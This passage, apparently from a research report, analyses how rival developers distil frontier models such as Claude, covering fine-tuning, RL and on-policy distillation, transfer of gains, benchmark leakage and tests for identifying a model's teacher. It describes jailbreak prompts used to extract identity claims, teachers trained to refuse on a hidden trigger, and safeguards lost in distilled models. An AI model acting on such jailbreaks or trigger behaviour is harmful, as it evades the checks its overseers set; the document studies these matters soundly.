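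The 12 points are also the best of eight results. Raoof and colleagues ran RL on eight sources of tasks, and the student's average score afterwards was 25.8%, about 2 points above its score after SFT. Three of the eight runs finished at or slightly below that SFT score. The best source consisted of short contest-style problems, each solved by a single Python function, with automatically generated tests. None of these problems required the student to navigate a large project, but it still became quicker at exploring the code, making a change and submitting it.

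Reinforcement learning (RL) can replace some of the teacher's data. An 8B student trained on 10,000 trajectories and with RL on 5,000 tasks averaged 27.9% over seven benchmarks, while one trained on 100,000 trajectories without RL averaged 27.4%. The student with more trajectories scored higher on the full SWE-bench Verified (38.9% to 31.9%), but the student with RL scored higher on Terminal-Bench (13.5% to 10.9%).

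A larger student can start learning without a teacher. Other teams used RL alone, on about 4,500 tasks, to raise Qwen3-32B's SWE-bench Verified score from 29.1% to 39.4% in one case and 42.2% in the other. These gains are substantial, but the same model reached 54.0% through SFT on GLM-4.7's trajectories.

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results for RL after SFT on bigger models. Most of the team works at Xiaomi, one of the companies Anthropic later accused. After SFT, partly on software trajectories from open models, a 30B Qwen3 model scored 35.8% on SWE-bench Verified. RL on about 150,000 attempts raised its score to 51.2%. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, RL raised the score from 67.8% to 74.2%. We can't tell how much of the 67.8% it scored before this RL stage came from training on other models' outputs.

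### Letting the teacher correct the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student acts and the teacher evaluates what it did. A model's policy is its way of choosing what to write next, and the training is "on-policy" because the student itself produces the training text. The student therefore trains on the situations its own mistakes create. SFT on a teacher's trajectories is off-policy.

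In the standard version, the student writes an attempt and the teacher reads it without writing anything. For each token yₜ in the attempt, training uses the score

Aₜ = log p_teacher(yₜ) − log p_student(yₜ)

where both probabilities depend on everything before that token. Suppose the student starts a command with "grep", which it had given a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives "grep" 0.8, the score is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and training makes the choice more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.30, and training makes it less likely. An attempt of 10,000 tokens produces 10,000 such scores, while ordinary RL on tests produces a single pass or fail.

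This method needs the teacher's probability for a token the student chose. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another language model, describes the least demanding form, which uses a single number per token and does not train on the test results. Other forms use the teacher's probabilities for its most likely tokens or for the entire vocabulary. A customer who receives only text cannot use any of these forms.

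| Method | Who attempts the task | What the developer needs from the teacher | Is text enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on trajectories | teacher | its reasoning and actions | yes |
| Standard on-policy distillation | student | its probability for each token the student wrote | no |
| RL with a teacher as grader | student | a score or verdict on the attempt | yes |
| On-policy distillation from text | student | advice, continuations or ratings in words | yes |

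Ma, Wei and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy training with the same teachers. They made specialists in mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering by applying RL to three copies of one Qwen3 model. They then used these specialists to teach two fresh copies of the starting model. The off-policy copy learned by SFT on the specialists' attempts. The on-policy copy made its own attempts, and each went to the specialist for that subject. The table gives scores with R in brackets, averaged over two tests for mathematics and for instruction-following.

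| Subject | Starting model | Specialist | SFT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50.0 | 59.2 | 57.5 (0.81) | 58.4 (0.91) |
| Instruction-following | 63.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 (1.01) | 85.9 (0.95) |
| Software engineering | 35.8 | 51.2 | 45.8 (0.65) | 50.4 (0.95) |

SFT worked well for instruction-following, where the model usually gives a single answer, but fell furthest behind in software engineering, where the model takes up to 50 turns. This pattern would make sense if mistakes accumulate over long tasks. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain, because the difference was 23 of the 500 SWE-bench issues in a single run and the researchers were testing their own method. *Open-MOPD* (2026), an experiment with a 3B model, found that students learned much less from some specialists than from others, even when every question went to the right specialist.

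Even a company that could see a rival model's token probabilities might struggle to use them. When Ma, Wei and colleagues replaced their specialist mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B, a much larger and more capable model, the student's average in mathematics fell from 50.0% to 48.6%. In a version that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, it fell below 1%. The specialists were developed from the same model as the student and wrote similarly, whereas Qwen3-235B differed from the student about five times as much at the start. Claude or GPT would differ at least as much from a Chinese developer's model.

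*Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) notes that on-policy methods also need a reasonably competent student. A teacher's corrections help little if the student's every attempt goes wrong in the first few steps. Developers therefore tend to run SFT before on-policy training too.

### On-policy distillation from text alone

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does not need the teacher's probabilities. The student works on a task and can write to a stronger model for advice when it chooses. If it succeeds after asking, the developer keeps the record. The student later tries the same task again without help. Two copies of the student then score every token of the new attempt, and one of them can also read the record of the earlier success. If that copy assigns a token a higher probability than the other copy does, training encourages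 the token. The score has the same form as Aₜ above, but both probabilities come from the student's own weights, so the stronger model only has to supply text. The student is also trained with RL on task success at the same time.

The researchers trained a 4B Qwen3.5 model on tasks that included coding, shopping and web design, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the adviser. They tested every version without the adviser.

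| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.3 |
| RL, no adviser | 54.2 |
| RL with an adviser, no distillation | 47.5 |
| RL and distillation from the student's own unaided successes | 52.1 |
| RL with an adviser, SFT on the successes after asking | 55.4 |
| RL with an adviser, on-policy distillation (full method) | 59.8 |
| The adviser itself | 80.7 |

Using an adviser without the distillation step did harm because the student came to rely on it. That student scored 62.4 with the adviser available, the highest of any student, but 14.9 points lower without it. SFT on the same successes recovered much of the loss, and on-policy training added another 4.4 points. When Luo and colleagues removed the adviser's replies from the records but kept the student's questions and actions, the final score fell by 2.9 points, so the replies contributed something beyond the successful solution itself.

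R for the full method is 14.5/35.4, or 0.41. RL alone accounted for 8.9 of those 14.5 points, so the counterfactual gain from the adviser was 5.6 points. In coding, the student solved 35 of 128 tasks before training, 41 after RL alone and 47 with the full method, while the adviser solved 100. None of the five earlier text-only methods in the comparison beat the untrained student at coding, and all five had lower average scores than RL alone.

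The full method also improved scores on outside tests. The 4B model rose from 23.1% to 28.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 11.2% to 16.5% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a harder set of software tasks. A 9B model gained 9.9 and 4.4 points on the same tests. This comparison did not include a model trained with RL alone, so some of the gain may not come from the adviser. Luo and colleagues tried no student above 9B, and some of them also built the test environment and the RL method they compared against.

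The method needs few exchanges with the adviser, so a campaign of this kind would be hard to notice by volume alone. The training run had 6,400 attempts. The student had access to the adviser in only some of them, and used it in about half of those or fewer.

### Does distillation matter less as reinforcement learning grows?

Lambert thinks it does. By his account, Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thinks the opposite, now that distillation happens during RL. Thompson also wrote in Stratechery's *the copium wars* that the leading companies' advantage is still real. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he called distillation nearly impossible to stop and proposed that US law forbid contract terms against it, at least for American companies.

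Lambert's case rests partly on RL's growing share of the work. He also thinks the leading models are too expensive to grade a student's attempts at the scale RL requires, and that model graders are messy anyway.

In the experiments, students gained something from their own attempts that transcripts did not provide. RL added 12 points to Raoof and colleagues' 8B student in the best case and 15 to Ma, Wei and colleagues' 30B model. This doesn't show that the teacher matters less, because the 8B student got nothing from RL until SFT had made it competent. But the need for an outside teacher has probably shrunk. A developer that already has a capable agent can produce its own starting data, and the 32B results suggest that larger models need less of it. If the developer moved into a field where its model almost always fails, it would be in the same position as the 8B student before SFT, which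 is the exception Lambert allows.

GPT-5.3-Codex's last place directly supports Lambert's point that the strongest models are often poor teachers. But Lambert lists the OpenThoughts-Agent paper among his sources, so the result isn't independent confirmation. It also comes from an 8B student, and the capacity gap should matter less for larger students.

The cost of grading depends on how much the grader reads. Zhao and colleagues' successful trajectories averaged about 49,000 tokens. At that length, reading each of the 150,000 attempts in Ma, Wei and colleagues' software RL once would take about 7.4 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $74,000, which any of the accused companies could afford. Grading after each of 50 steps, and rereading the history so far each time, would cost about 25 times as much, or $1.8 million. A run with a hundred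 times as many attempts would cost $7.4 million even if the grader read each attempt only once. Lambert is therefore probably right about large runs that need constant grading, but not about small ones. He also suggests that DeepSeek may have wanted Claude's grades to start off its own grader. A developer that did this would pay for the expensive grades only once.

A strong grader may be unnecessary for software, where programs can check the work. Raoof and colleagues scored their RL attempts by running tests, and Ma, Wei and colleagues ran their software RL in a sandbox where the code could execute. Teachers should be more useful as graders for work that no program can check, such as writing or open-ended research, but none of these experiments measures how much a better grader would help with such work.

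Thompson is right about the technique, because on-policy distillation brings teachers into the stage where the student practises, and developers increasingly use it. But distillation can become more important in post-training without a rival's model becoming more important. *MOPD-Router* (2026), which surveys the field, lists self-distillation among its main branches, and in *MOPD* and *Motif 3* all the teachers are the developer's own specialist models. Luo and colleagues show that a rival's text could also be used in this stage, so Lambert's flat statement that distillation doesn't work that way is too strong as a claim about what is possible. So far, the evidence that using it helps is a 5.6-point gain for a very small student.

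A teacher can also contribute to RL by making tasks and practice environments, as Anthropic says Zhipu and Xiaomi had Claude do. Lambert's argument about cost doesn't cover this contribution. A task costs money once, and a student can practise on it many times. The experiments suggest that the choice of tasks matters a great deal. In Raoof and colleagues' RL runs, SWE-bench results ranged from 21.0% to 35.7% when only the tasks changed, a wider range than they found when comparing five teachers in SFT.

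Writing RL tasks is the reported use of Claude most likely to keep its value as RL grows, but Claude has substitutes. Zhao and colleagues built 100,000 tasks with DeepSeek and Gemini models, and the best RL tasks in Raoof and colleagues' study were adapted programming-contest problems. Researchers could measure what Claude adds by having Claude and an open model each write a set of tasks from the same projects, then running the same RL on both sets.

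## Whether the gains spread beyond the copied tasks

A developer that trains on coding sessions from another company's model expects a better coding model. Whether the model also improves at law, biology or office work is disputed. Some predict that the student acquires the teacher's general reasoning, which helps on all tasks, while others predict that it picks up only the teacher's manner and the few skills used in the data. Because the largest campaigns concentrated on agentic coding, they can advance a rival's AI broadly only if at least some general reasoning transfers.

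### From copied style to copied working

The prediction that gains stay within the copied tasks dates from the early days of ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowdworkers rated the fine-tuned models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless the data heavily covered the task. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, which people liked even when the facts were wrong. More imitation data of the same general kind helped little, but a stronger base model helped much more.

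Most of that data consisted of finished answers. Developers now collect reasoning traces too, and student models trained on them have made large gains on hard tests. DeepSeek's R1 students improved in science and programming as well as mathematics, but the R1 examples they trained on also covered those subjects, so the result is little evidence of whether gains spread beyond the copied tasks.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained on mathematics alone. They had Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, solve 3,000 problems 16 times each, and fine-tuned several students on the 22,222 attempts that reached the right answer. The table gives each student's score before and after on three broader tests. (MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, including some mathematics.)

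| Student | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28.1 → 35.3 | 14.4 → 21.3 | 8.9 → 13.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.1 → 52.9 | 16.2 → 29.6 | 19.8 → 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.2 → 50.6 | 27.2 → 24.0 | 5.6 → 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.9 → 42.3 | 24.5 → 32.7 | 17.7 → 21.5 |

Eleven of the twelve scores rose. This may reflect better general reasoning, but some of the rise probably came from students learning to give usable answers. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the two Qwen3 students started well below that. They must often have failed to give a usable answer, and training on almost any well-formed answers might have fixed the problem. The Llama student is better evidence of improved reasoning, because its developer had already trained it to follow instructions and it still improved on all three tests.

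The students evidently weren't learning facts. When Yu and colleagues trained them only on attempts that reached a wrong answer, they kept 94.7% of the gain in mathematics, and their averages on the broader tests stayed within about a point and a half of those in the table. Two larger Qwen3 models did about as well when trained only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight as when trained on a random selection. Yu and colleagues conclude that a student mainly learns how to reason (to split a problem up, connect the steps and keep going for longer) and then applies this to knowledge it already has.

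If so, the two predictions conflict less than they seem to. The student models of 2023 also copied a style, but it was a style of presenting answers. A way of working through problems is useful in many subjects. However, a 2026 model that already reasons at length has little of this left to learn, and learning it doesn't give the model facts it lacks.

### Anthropic's claims about its own experiments

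Anthropic argues in its September 2026 report that general reasoning drives performance on nearly every task, so a company that captures Claude's reasoning would gain well beyond the skills it targeted. Citing its own research, Anthropic claims that distillation significantly improved agentic work, coding, data analysis and logical reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, and that a distilled model "can help achieve dangerous capabilities", including biological and cyber ones, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

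The report names no student models and gives no data sizes or scores for this research, so outsiders cannot use it to check either claim. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. The claim about volume is easy to believe, because 1,000 well-chosen traces nearly doubled a student's score on competition mathematics. But it is vague, because the campaigns in the report range from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges, and "fewer" could mean fewer than either.

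The claim about dangerous capabilities matters more, but its wording is weak. Anthropic doesn't say how much more help the distilled model gave than the same student gave before distillation. "Little" data on biology could still include some. A student can also do better on a test of dangerous skills without becoming more capable, because it refuses less often, and Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model. An experiment would have to count refusals separately to distinguish fewer refusals from greater ability.

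Gains spreading to cyber skills is more plausible than gains spreading to biology. Finding a vulnerability mostly involves reading code, running it and forming theories about why it misbehaves, which are also routine steps for a coding agent. Biology depends more on specific knowledge, and if Yu and colleagues are right, reasoning traces on other subjects would only help a student model use the biology it has already learned. That could still matter for a large student model trained on most of the published literature.

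Zhipu's behaviour suggests that its researchers did not expect the gains from general reasoning traces to spread enough even to cyber skills. According to Anthropic, the company was already collecting Claude's reasoning on a large scale when it built hacking challenges and ran a separate campaign to get a US model's solutions to them.

### Evidence that spread depends on the pairing

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, tested whether students absorb reasoning patterns or answers. They used standard on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's probabilities. In one experiment, they compared students trained on three sets of 25,000 mathematics problems: one that the teacher had solved in all four attempts, one that it had never solved, and a random selection. The students performed almost equally well. The teacher had no correct answers to pass on for the problems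 it had never solved, so the useful part must have been the way it reasoned.

That reasoning spread widely when teacher and student came from the same base model. Students trained only on short English problems approached their teacher's level on Chinese problems and on long problems made by joining several together. Training on mathematics brought them close to the teacher's level in coding, and training on coding or science improved their mathematics.

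When the teacher and student had different origins, the student improved mainly on the kind of task it had trained on. One 7B student learned much less from a 14B teacher of different origin than from a 7B teacher that shared its origin, although the 14B teacher was clearly better at mathematics. On long problems, the student hardly gained from the 14B teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that shared origin is a sign of how compatible the two models' habits are.

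Claude and GPT don't share a base model with Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek's models, so this result favours the narrow prediction for campaigns. However, the result may not apply to them, because a campaign usually collects text rather than the teacher's probabilities. The Llama student in the table above learned from text that a Qwen model wrote, and its gains did spread.

The effects that spread beyond the copied tasks can also be harmful. One of the teachers in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* was strong in mathematics but worse at science than its student. Training on that teacher lowered the student's science score, even when all the training problems were mathematical. A student may become more like its teacher overall, including in its weaknesses.

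Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReAD*, measured side effects more systematically. They distilled Llama 3.3 70B into Llama 3.1 8B, spending the whole training budget on one of eight skills at a time, and then tested all eight. The skills were general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, tool use, long documents, following instructions and working in several languages. The results fill a matrix with entries

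Tᵢⱼ(B) = (score on skill j after B tokens of training on skill i) − (score on skill j before training)

The eight entries where i = j are gains on the trained skill, and the other 56 are effects on skills that weren't trained. Most of those 56 would be positive if distillation taught general reasoning, and near zero if it taught isolated skills.

Cheng and colleagues found neither pattern. At 20 million tokens, the side effects were weak and scattered. At 150 million, the trained skill had gained 4.79 points on average, but the other skills had lost an average of 1.57. Counting all eight skills equally, the student got slightly worse, because one gain of 4.79 does not make up for seven losses of 1.57:

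(4.79 − 7 × 1.57) / 8 ≈ −0.8

Gains on the trained skill also shrank as the token budget grew. The skills that improved most gained more between 20 and 80 million tokens than between 80 and 150 million, while the damage elsewhere kept growing. These are averages, and individual results varied widely. For example, the instruction-following score rose from 49.2 to between 67.9 and 72.6 at the largest budget, depending on the method.

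Yu and colleagues used the same 8B Llama model and saw its scores rise outside mathematics. The amount of data can't easily explain the difference, since their correct attempts totaled roughly 30 million tokens, between the two smaller budgets in *ReAD*. The difference between the teachers is a more likely explanation. The attempts from Qwen3-4B may have shown the Llama student a more thorough way of working than its own, whereas the older, larger Llama teacher in *ReAD* mostly provided better answers in a familiar style. However, the two papers used different tests, and nobody has run both teachers under the same conditions.

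A developer can avoid much of the damage by mixing training data for different skills. When Cheng and colleagues used their proposed method, which adjusts the mixture during training, the average gain on the target stayed at 4.79 and the loss elsewhere shrank to 0.38. Companies that train large models routinely mix their data, so a campaign's coding data would be one of many sources. Mixing reduces the losses on other tasks, but it may also reduce any broad benefit from the coding data.

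### What a student can lose

Distillation can even lower a student's score in subjects the training data doesn't cover. Researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' replies to everyday chat requests, then tested them on 200 problems per benchmark. Knowledge and instruction-following scores mostly stayed the same, but some students became much worse at mathematics. Qwen models got worse even when the replies came from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The researchers tentatively suggest that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning without being able to reason well in it. The harm was shallow, because a little further training on replies the student had written before the experiment restored most of its ability.

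A company that distils can therefore repair such losses with little effort if it notices them. The result also suggests that imitating a reasoning style may not always help. A base model with no settled way of reasoning can improve by adopting a teacher's, but a model already trained with RL to reason well in its own way may lose some of that ability.

Some reasoning that reaches the correct answer is also bad training material. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two pipelines that differed only in whether the model was given the correct answer before writing out its reasoning. The student trained on reasoning written with the answer in view scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500. Most of the drop came from traces that stated the known answer early and then justified it. A company that collects only final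 answers from a rival and has another model invent the reasoning would risk the same damage.

In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, a position paper that collects other researchers' findings, Wang (2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks miss many losses. A student that matches its teacher's score therefore may not have its teacher's ability. Suppose teacher and student both answer 80% of questions correctly when the answer is in the documents they receive. When the documents contain no answer, the teacher reports that the answer is missing 90% of the time and the student 60%. The gap recovered, R, is 1 on the first test, but anyone relying on the student would get many more invented answers than from the teacher.

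Wang's list of abilities includes knowing when not to answer, recovering from one's own mistakes, choosing tools sensibly and coping with unusual inputs. Wang cites a study of distilled code models in which deliberately awkward inputs reduced the students' performance by up to 285% more than their teachers'. At that extreme, an attack that lowered the teacher's score by 10 points would lower the student's by 38.5. If campaigns produce students like this, benchmark scores will make a rival seem closer to the leading models than its customers find it to be. Wang doesn't show how common such losses are in models near the frontier, and a large developer could correct them in later training stages.

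### How a benchmark can show spread that isn't there

A student model's score can rise on a subject it was never trained on because its teacher was trained on the test questions. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) set up this situation in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on GPQA questions, including those in the Diamond test, then had it generate 3,000 replies to general questions and 3,000 number sequences, all unrelated to GPQA. They trained students on each kind of text and tested them on GPQA. They repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma models.

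All four students improved. The average gain was 4.81 points from training on the general replies and 3.17 from training on the number sequences, which contain no science. The usual precaution of searching the training data for test questions would have found none.

The fair comparison is with a clean teacher, one that never trained on the test. Mansurov and colleagues ran this control for their smallest student, the 0.6B Qwen model. The table shows how much its score changed from text alone. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

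| Test and training text | Clean teacher | Teacher trained on the benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, number sequences | +2.02 | +3.54 | 1.52 |
| GPQA, general replies | 0.00 | +5.05 | 5.05 |
| ARC, number sequences | −2.56 | +6.31 | 8.87 |
| ARC, general replies | −0.77 | +7.25 | 8.02 |

The GPQA results are fragile because a gain of 5.05 points on 198 questions is only ten more correct answers, and most of the experiments used a single random seed. The differences on ARC are larger and rest on many more questions, but the teacher had been trained on ARC's training questions and not its test questions, so it was passing on what it had learned about the subject or the format, which isn't cheating. The two Gemma students gained less than a point on ARC from either kind of text.

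Teacher and student also came from the same model family in every case. Earlier research on traits that pass through number sequences found that the effect occurs only when the two models share a base model, so Claude is unlikely to pass much to Kimi by that route. Leakage through ordinary text is more plausible. A teacher that has memorised a test may produce practice problems very similar to those on the test, and a student trained on them would look as if it had learned the subject.

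Even without a leak, a developer can also target well-known tests by choosing prompts that resemble the questions, keeping the version of the model that scores best, and stopping when the score it will publish looks good. Research that isn't trying to inflate scores can have a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues drew their training prompts from the same benchmarks they tested on, leaving out the test questions, so their gains on the trained skill may not extend to other tests of that skill. Epoch's worry that distilled models do better on popular benchmarks than on other work could be true for any of these reasons.

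Students don't acquire every property of their teacher. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger, which they did almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' text refused no more often than before, but a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused up to 85.5% of the time. Students learn little from text about behaviour that the text never shows. That would help to explain why safeguards aren't passed on through distillation, since a model's refusals of dangerous requests rarely appear in collected coding sessions.

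### Designing a fair test of breadth

To test whether gains spread, researchers can train two copies of the same student model. One trains on the rival teacher's outputs in a single field, such as coding. The other trains on the best freely available teacher's responses to the same prompts, with the same number of tokens. This second copy serves as a control because extra training can change scores whoever wrote the text, as training on the outputs of Mansurov and colleagues' clean teacher did. The researchers then search the data to confirm that it leaves out the other fields they plan to test, and test both copies in coding and in those fields.

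Researchers should give both teachers the same new questions, written after both finished training and kept off the internet. If a teacher scores 85 on a public test and 75 on new questions of equal difficulty, while each of the other models scores the same on both tests, about 10 points of the teacher's apparent lead came from exposure to the public test.

The example below reuses the student from the first section, whose coding score rose from 40 to 58 with the rival's data or to 52 with a free teacher's. All the numbers are invented.

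| Field | Start | Free teacher's data | Rival's data | Rival teacher | Counterfactual gain | Share of the teacher's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (trained) | 40 | 52 | 58 | 70 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Cyber security | 30 | 33 | 36 | 60 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Biology | 45 | 46 | 46 | 65 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Contract law | 50 | 49 | 48 | 70 | −1 | −0.05 |

The last column divides the counterfactual gain by the teacher's lead at the start, so that fields with large and small gaps can be compared. In this example, half of the effect spread to a neighbouring field and none spread further. An average over the three untrained fields would be 0.02 and hide the most important result, the gain in cyber security. Without the control, the student would seem to have gained 6 points in cyber security and 1 point in biology.

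Detecting differences this small requires long tests. If two models each answer about half the questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.5/n) for n questions. A 3-point difference is twice its standard error when n is about 2,200. Giving both models the same questions reduces that number, because the models tend to fail on the same hard ones, but 198 questions would still be too few. Researchers should also repeat the training with several random seeds and record refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

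The result could depend on which student model is used. A base model might improve in every field just by learning to reason at length, so the student should already reason well after RL, as the accused companies' models do. It should also be large, since the students had 14 billion parameters or fewer in all the experiments described here that measured how far gains spread.

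## What a finished model reveals about its teachers

A provider's account records may show who collected a teacher's outputs. Outsiders cannot repeat a rival's training, but they can test the finished model for traces of those outputs in what it writes. The simplest trace is the model giving another company's name as its own, and the most elaborate is a statistical mark that a provider hides in its text before anyone collects it. Either can be evidence of exposure, meaning that the student trained on text from a particular teacher, but these tests mostly can't show how much the student learned from that text.

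### Models that call themselves Claude

Kimi K3 sometimes says it is Claude when users ask in English who made it. Many people take this as a sign of careless distillation.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a measurement. The researchers recorded the true identity of eight models and prepared 50 questions about a model's developer, partners, technology and location. Developers train models to answer such questions correctly, so the researchers put the questions inside jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past that training. A program tried the prompts, varied the ones that worked, and tried again. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the recorded facts. The score is the number of contradictions divided by the number of attempts.

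In the strict version, an answer counts only if the model claims to be another known model. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max both scored 0.25, and 32% of Qwen-Max's contradictions involved Claude. Claude and ByteDance's Doubao produced almost no contradictions.

When the researchers checked samples by hand, the grader was correct on 96% to 100% of the strict contradictions. Some of those contradictions may still be role-play, which some jailbreaks invite. When Lee and colleagues counted only cases whose prompts contained no identity-related words, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The test can also miss heavy use of a teacher. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as a model designed around GPT's outputs, but it mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, as its developer.

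A model can also name another company as its maker even if its developer never queried that company's models. One reason is that the web contains a lot of AI-written text. Olmo 3's pretraining data contain 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT. Before any fine-tuning, Olmo 3 32B identified itself as a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers to identity questions and as Claude in 4.0%. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288 on Lee and colleagues' strict test, higher than any Qwen model they tested.

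Developers can also download public collections of other models' answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 500 examples from a public set of GPT-4 answers as the ordinary, "clean" part of its training data. A company that did the same would be training its model on GPT-4's answers without sending OpenAI any requests.

A model may also identify itself as its teacher because it recognises the teacher's style. In 2026 researchers collected several teachers' answers to 1,000 everyday requests, removed every example that named a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The 32B Olmo base model identified itself as Claude 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after training on answers written by people. Pretraining had probably already linked Claude's style with its name. In a follow-up test, answers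 with the same content in a very different style had almost no such effect on two of the three models.

The tuned models usually named older, better-known versions instead of their teacher, so a claim to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak evidence of which Claude model wrote the data. Tuning Olmo on answers from some teachers, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly changed what it called itself.

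The identity a finished model claims can change just as easily. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, claimed to be Claude in 0.6% of answers before the experiment, 4.0% after training on the human answers and 40.3% after one pass through Claude's answers. Its answers on sensitive Chinese topics did not shift toward Claude's. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five samples, while Claude hedged every time. The researchers ran each experiment once, with 22 questions asked eight times each, so small differences mean little, but the rise from 4.0% to 40.3% is large.

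Olmo was 19 times as likely to claim to be Claude after training on Claude's answers as after training on human ones, so such a claim is some evidence that a model was exposed to Claude's answers. It isn't evidence of a distillation campaign, because a thousand everyday answers were enough to produce this effect, and a developer could pick up that many by accident. The popular inference from such a claim to distillation would also imply that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek's models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes says it is DeepSeek when users ask in Chinese.

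### Similar answers

A second approach compares what two models write, without relying on names. Lee and colleagues sent the same prompts to a suspect model and a reference model, then had a language model rate each pair of responses from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar) for style, logic and content. The score is the average rating. With GPT-4o as the reference, Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest at 3.63. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, Qwen-Max 4.17, and an earlier version of GPT-4o 4.24.

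To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on their evaluation data. On one set of prompts, its similarity rose from 3.55 after the first pass to 4.22 after the third. But they tested it on the same data, so the result shows only that a model's answers resemble those it was trained on.

Two models can write alike because both are competent, which can produce false positives. Two good solutions to the same mathematics problem reach the same answer, often by the same steps, so a student that improved through RL alone might move closer to every strong model. DeepSeek's R1 and its students provide a better check because R1 is known to be their teacher. All the scores below are for mathematics problems.

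| Model | Reference model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1-preview | 4.68 |
| OpenAI o1 | OpenAI o1-preview | 4.50 |
| R1's 32B Qwen student | DeepSeek R1 (its teacher) | 3.77 |
| R1's 32B Qwen student | OpenAI o1-preview | 3.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | OpenAI GPT-4o | 3.73 |

The student is barely closer to its real teacher than to o1-preview. R1, which may or may not have been distilled from OpenAI's models, scores as more similar to o1-preview than OpenAI's own o1 does. If the score measured distillation, R1 would be far more heavily distilled than a student that DeepSeek openly trained on R1's outputs. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) tested such measures directly and similarly found that neither similarity nor perplexity (how improbable a text is under a model) was enough to identify a teacher reliably.

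### Classifiers that pick out a teacher

Grammar identifies a model's teacher better than overall resemblance does. *Who Taught You That?* introduced a classifier that uses sequences of parts of speech instead of words. "We first check the parity" becomes pronoun, adverb, verb, determiner, noun. This pattern is unrelated to the topic but may be more common in one teacher's writing than in another's. The classifier scored well above the 20% expected by chance, though the researchers thought it left considerable room for improvement.

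Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed the idea into a method called SCOUT:

1. Send the same prompts to the suspect model and to a pool of candidate teachers.
2. Count every run of three to five parts of speech in each response, and average each candidate's counts into a profile.
3. Drop the 15% of patterns whose frequency differs least between candidates.
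4. Measure the distance from the suspect's responses to each profile.
5. Compare that distance with how far the other candidates are from the same profile.

The last step matters because some models write in a way that is close to everybody's. The score for a candidate T is

Z = (suspect's average distance to T − other candidates' average distance to T) / spread of the other candidates' distances

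and the lowest Z wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspect is 0.28 from GPT and 0.30 from R1, so GPT looks closer. The other candidates average 0.29 from GPT with a spread of 0.05, and 0.42 from R1 with a spread of 0.06. Z is then −0.2 for GPT and −2.0 for R1. The suspect is unusually close only to R1. SCOUT can also decline to name anyone if the two best scores are too close together.

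Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models built from R1's 1.5B and 7B students. Ten of the twelve had been trained further, for example with RL, without any more of R1's text. With 200 prompts and ten candidates, SCOUT picked R1 as the teacher of all twelve, on both mathematics and conversation. It picked other candidates for the two base models that had not been trained on R1's outputs. R1's traces evidently survive a good deal of later training.

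In that test, SCOUT had to choose one of the ten. The researchers also tested whether it could answer "none of these", using newly distilled students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. It identified the teacher of 18 of 19 mathematics students and 15 of 19 conversation students, and named no teacher when they removed the real one from the pool. With zero errors in 19, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 15%. SCOUT identified the exact teacher much less reliably when the pool included the teacher's close relatives. Jang and colleagues warn against treating a match as conclusive, or the absence of one as proof that a developer didn't use a teacher.

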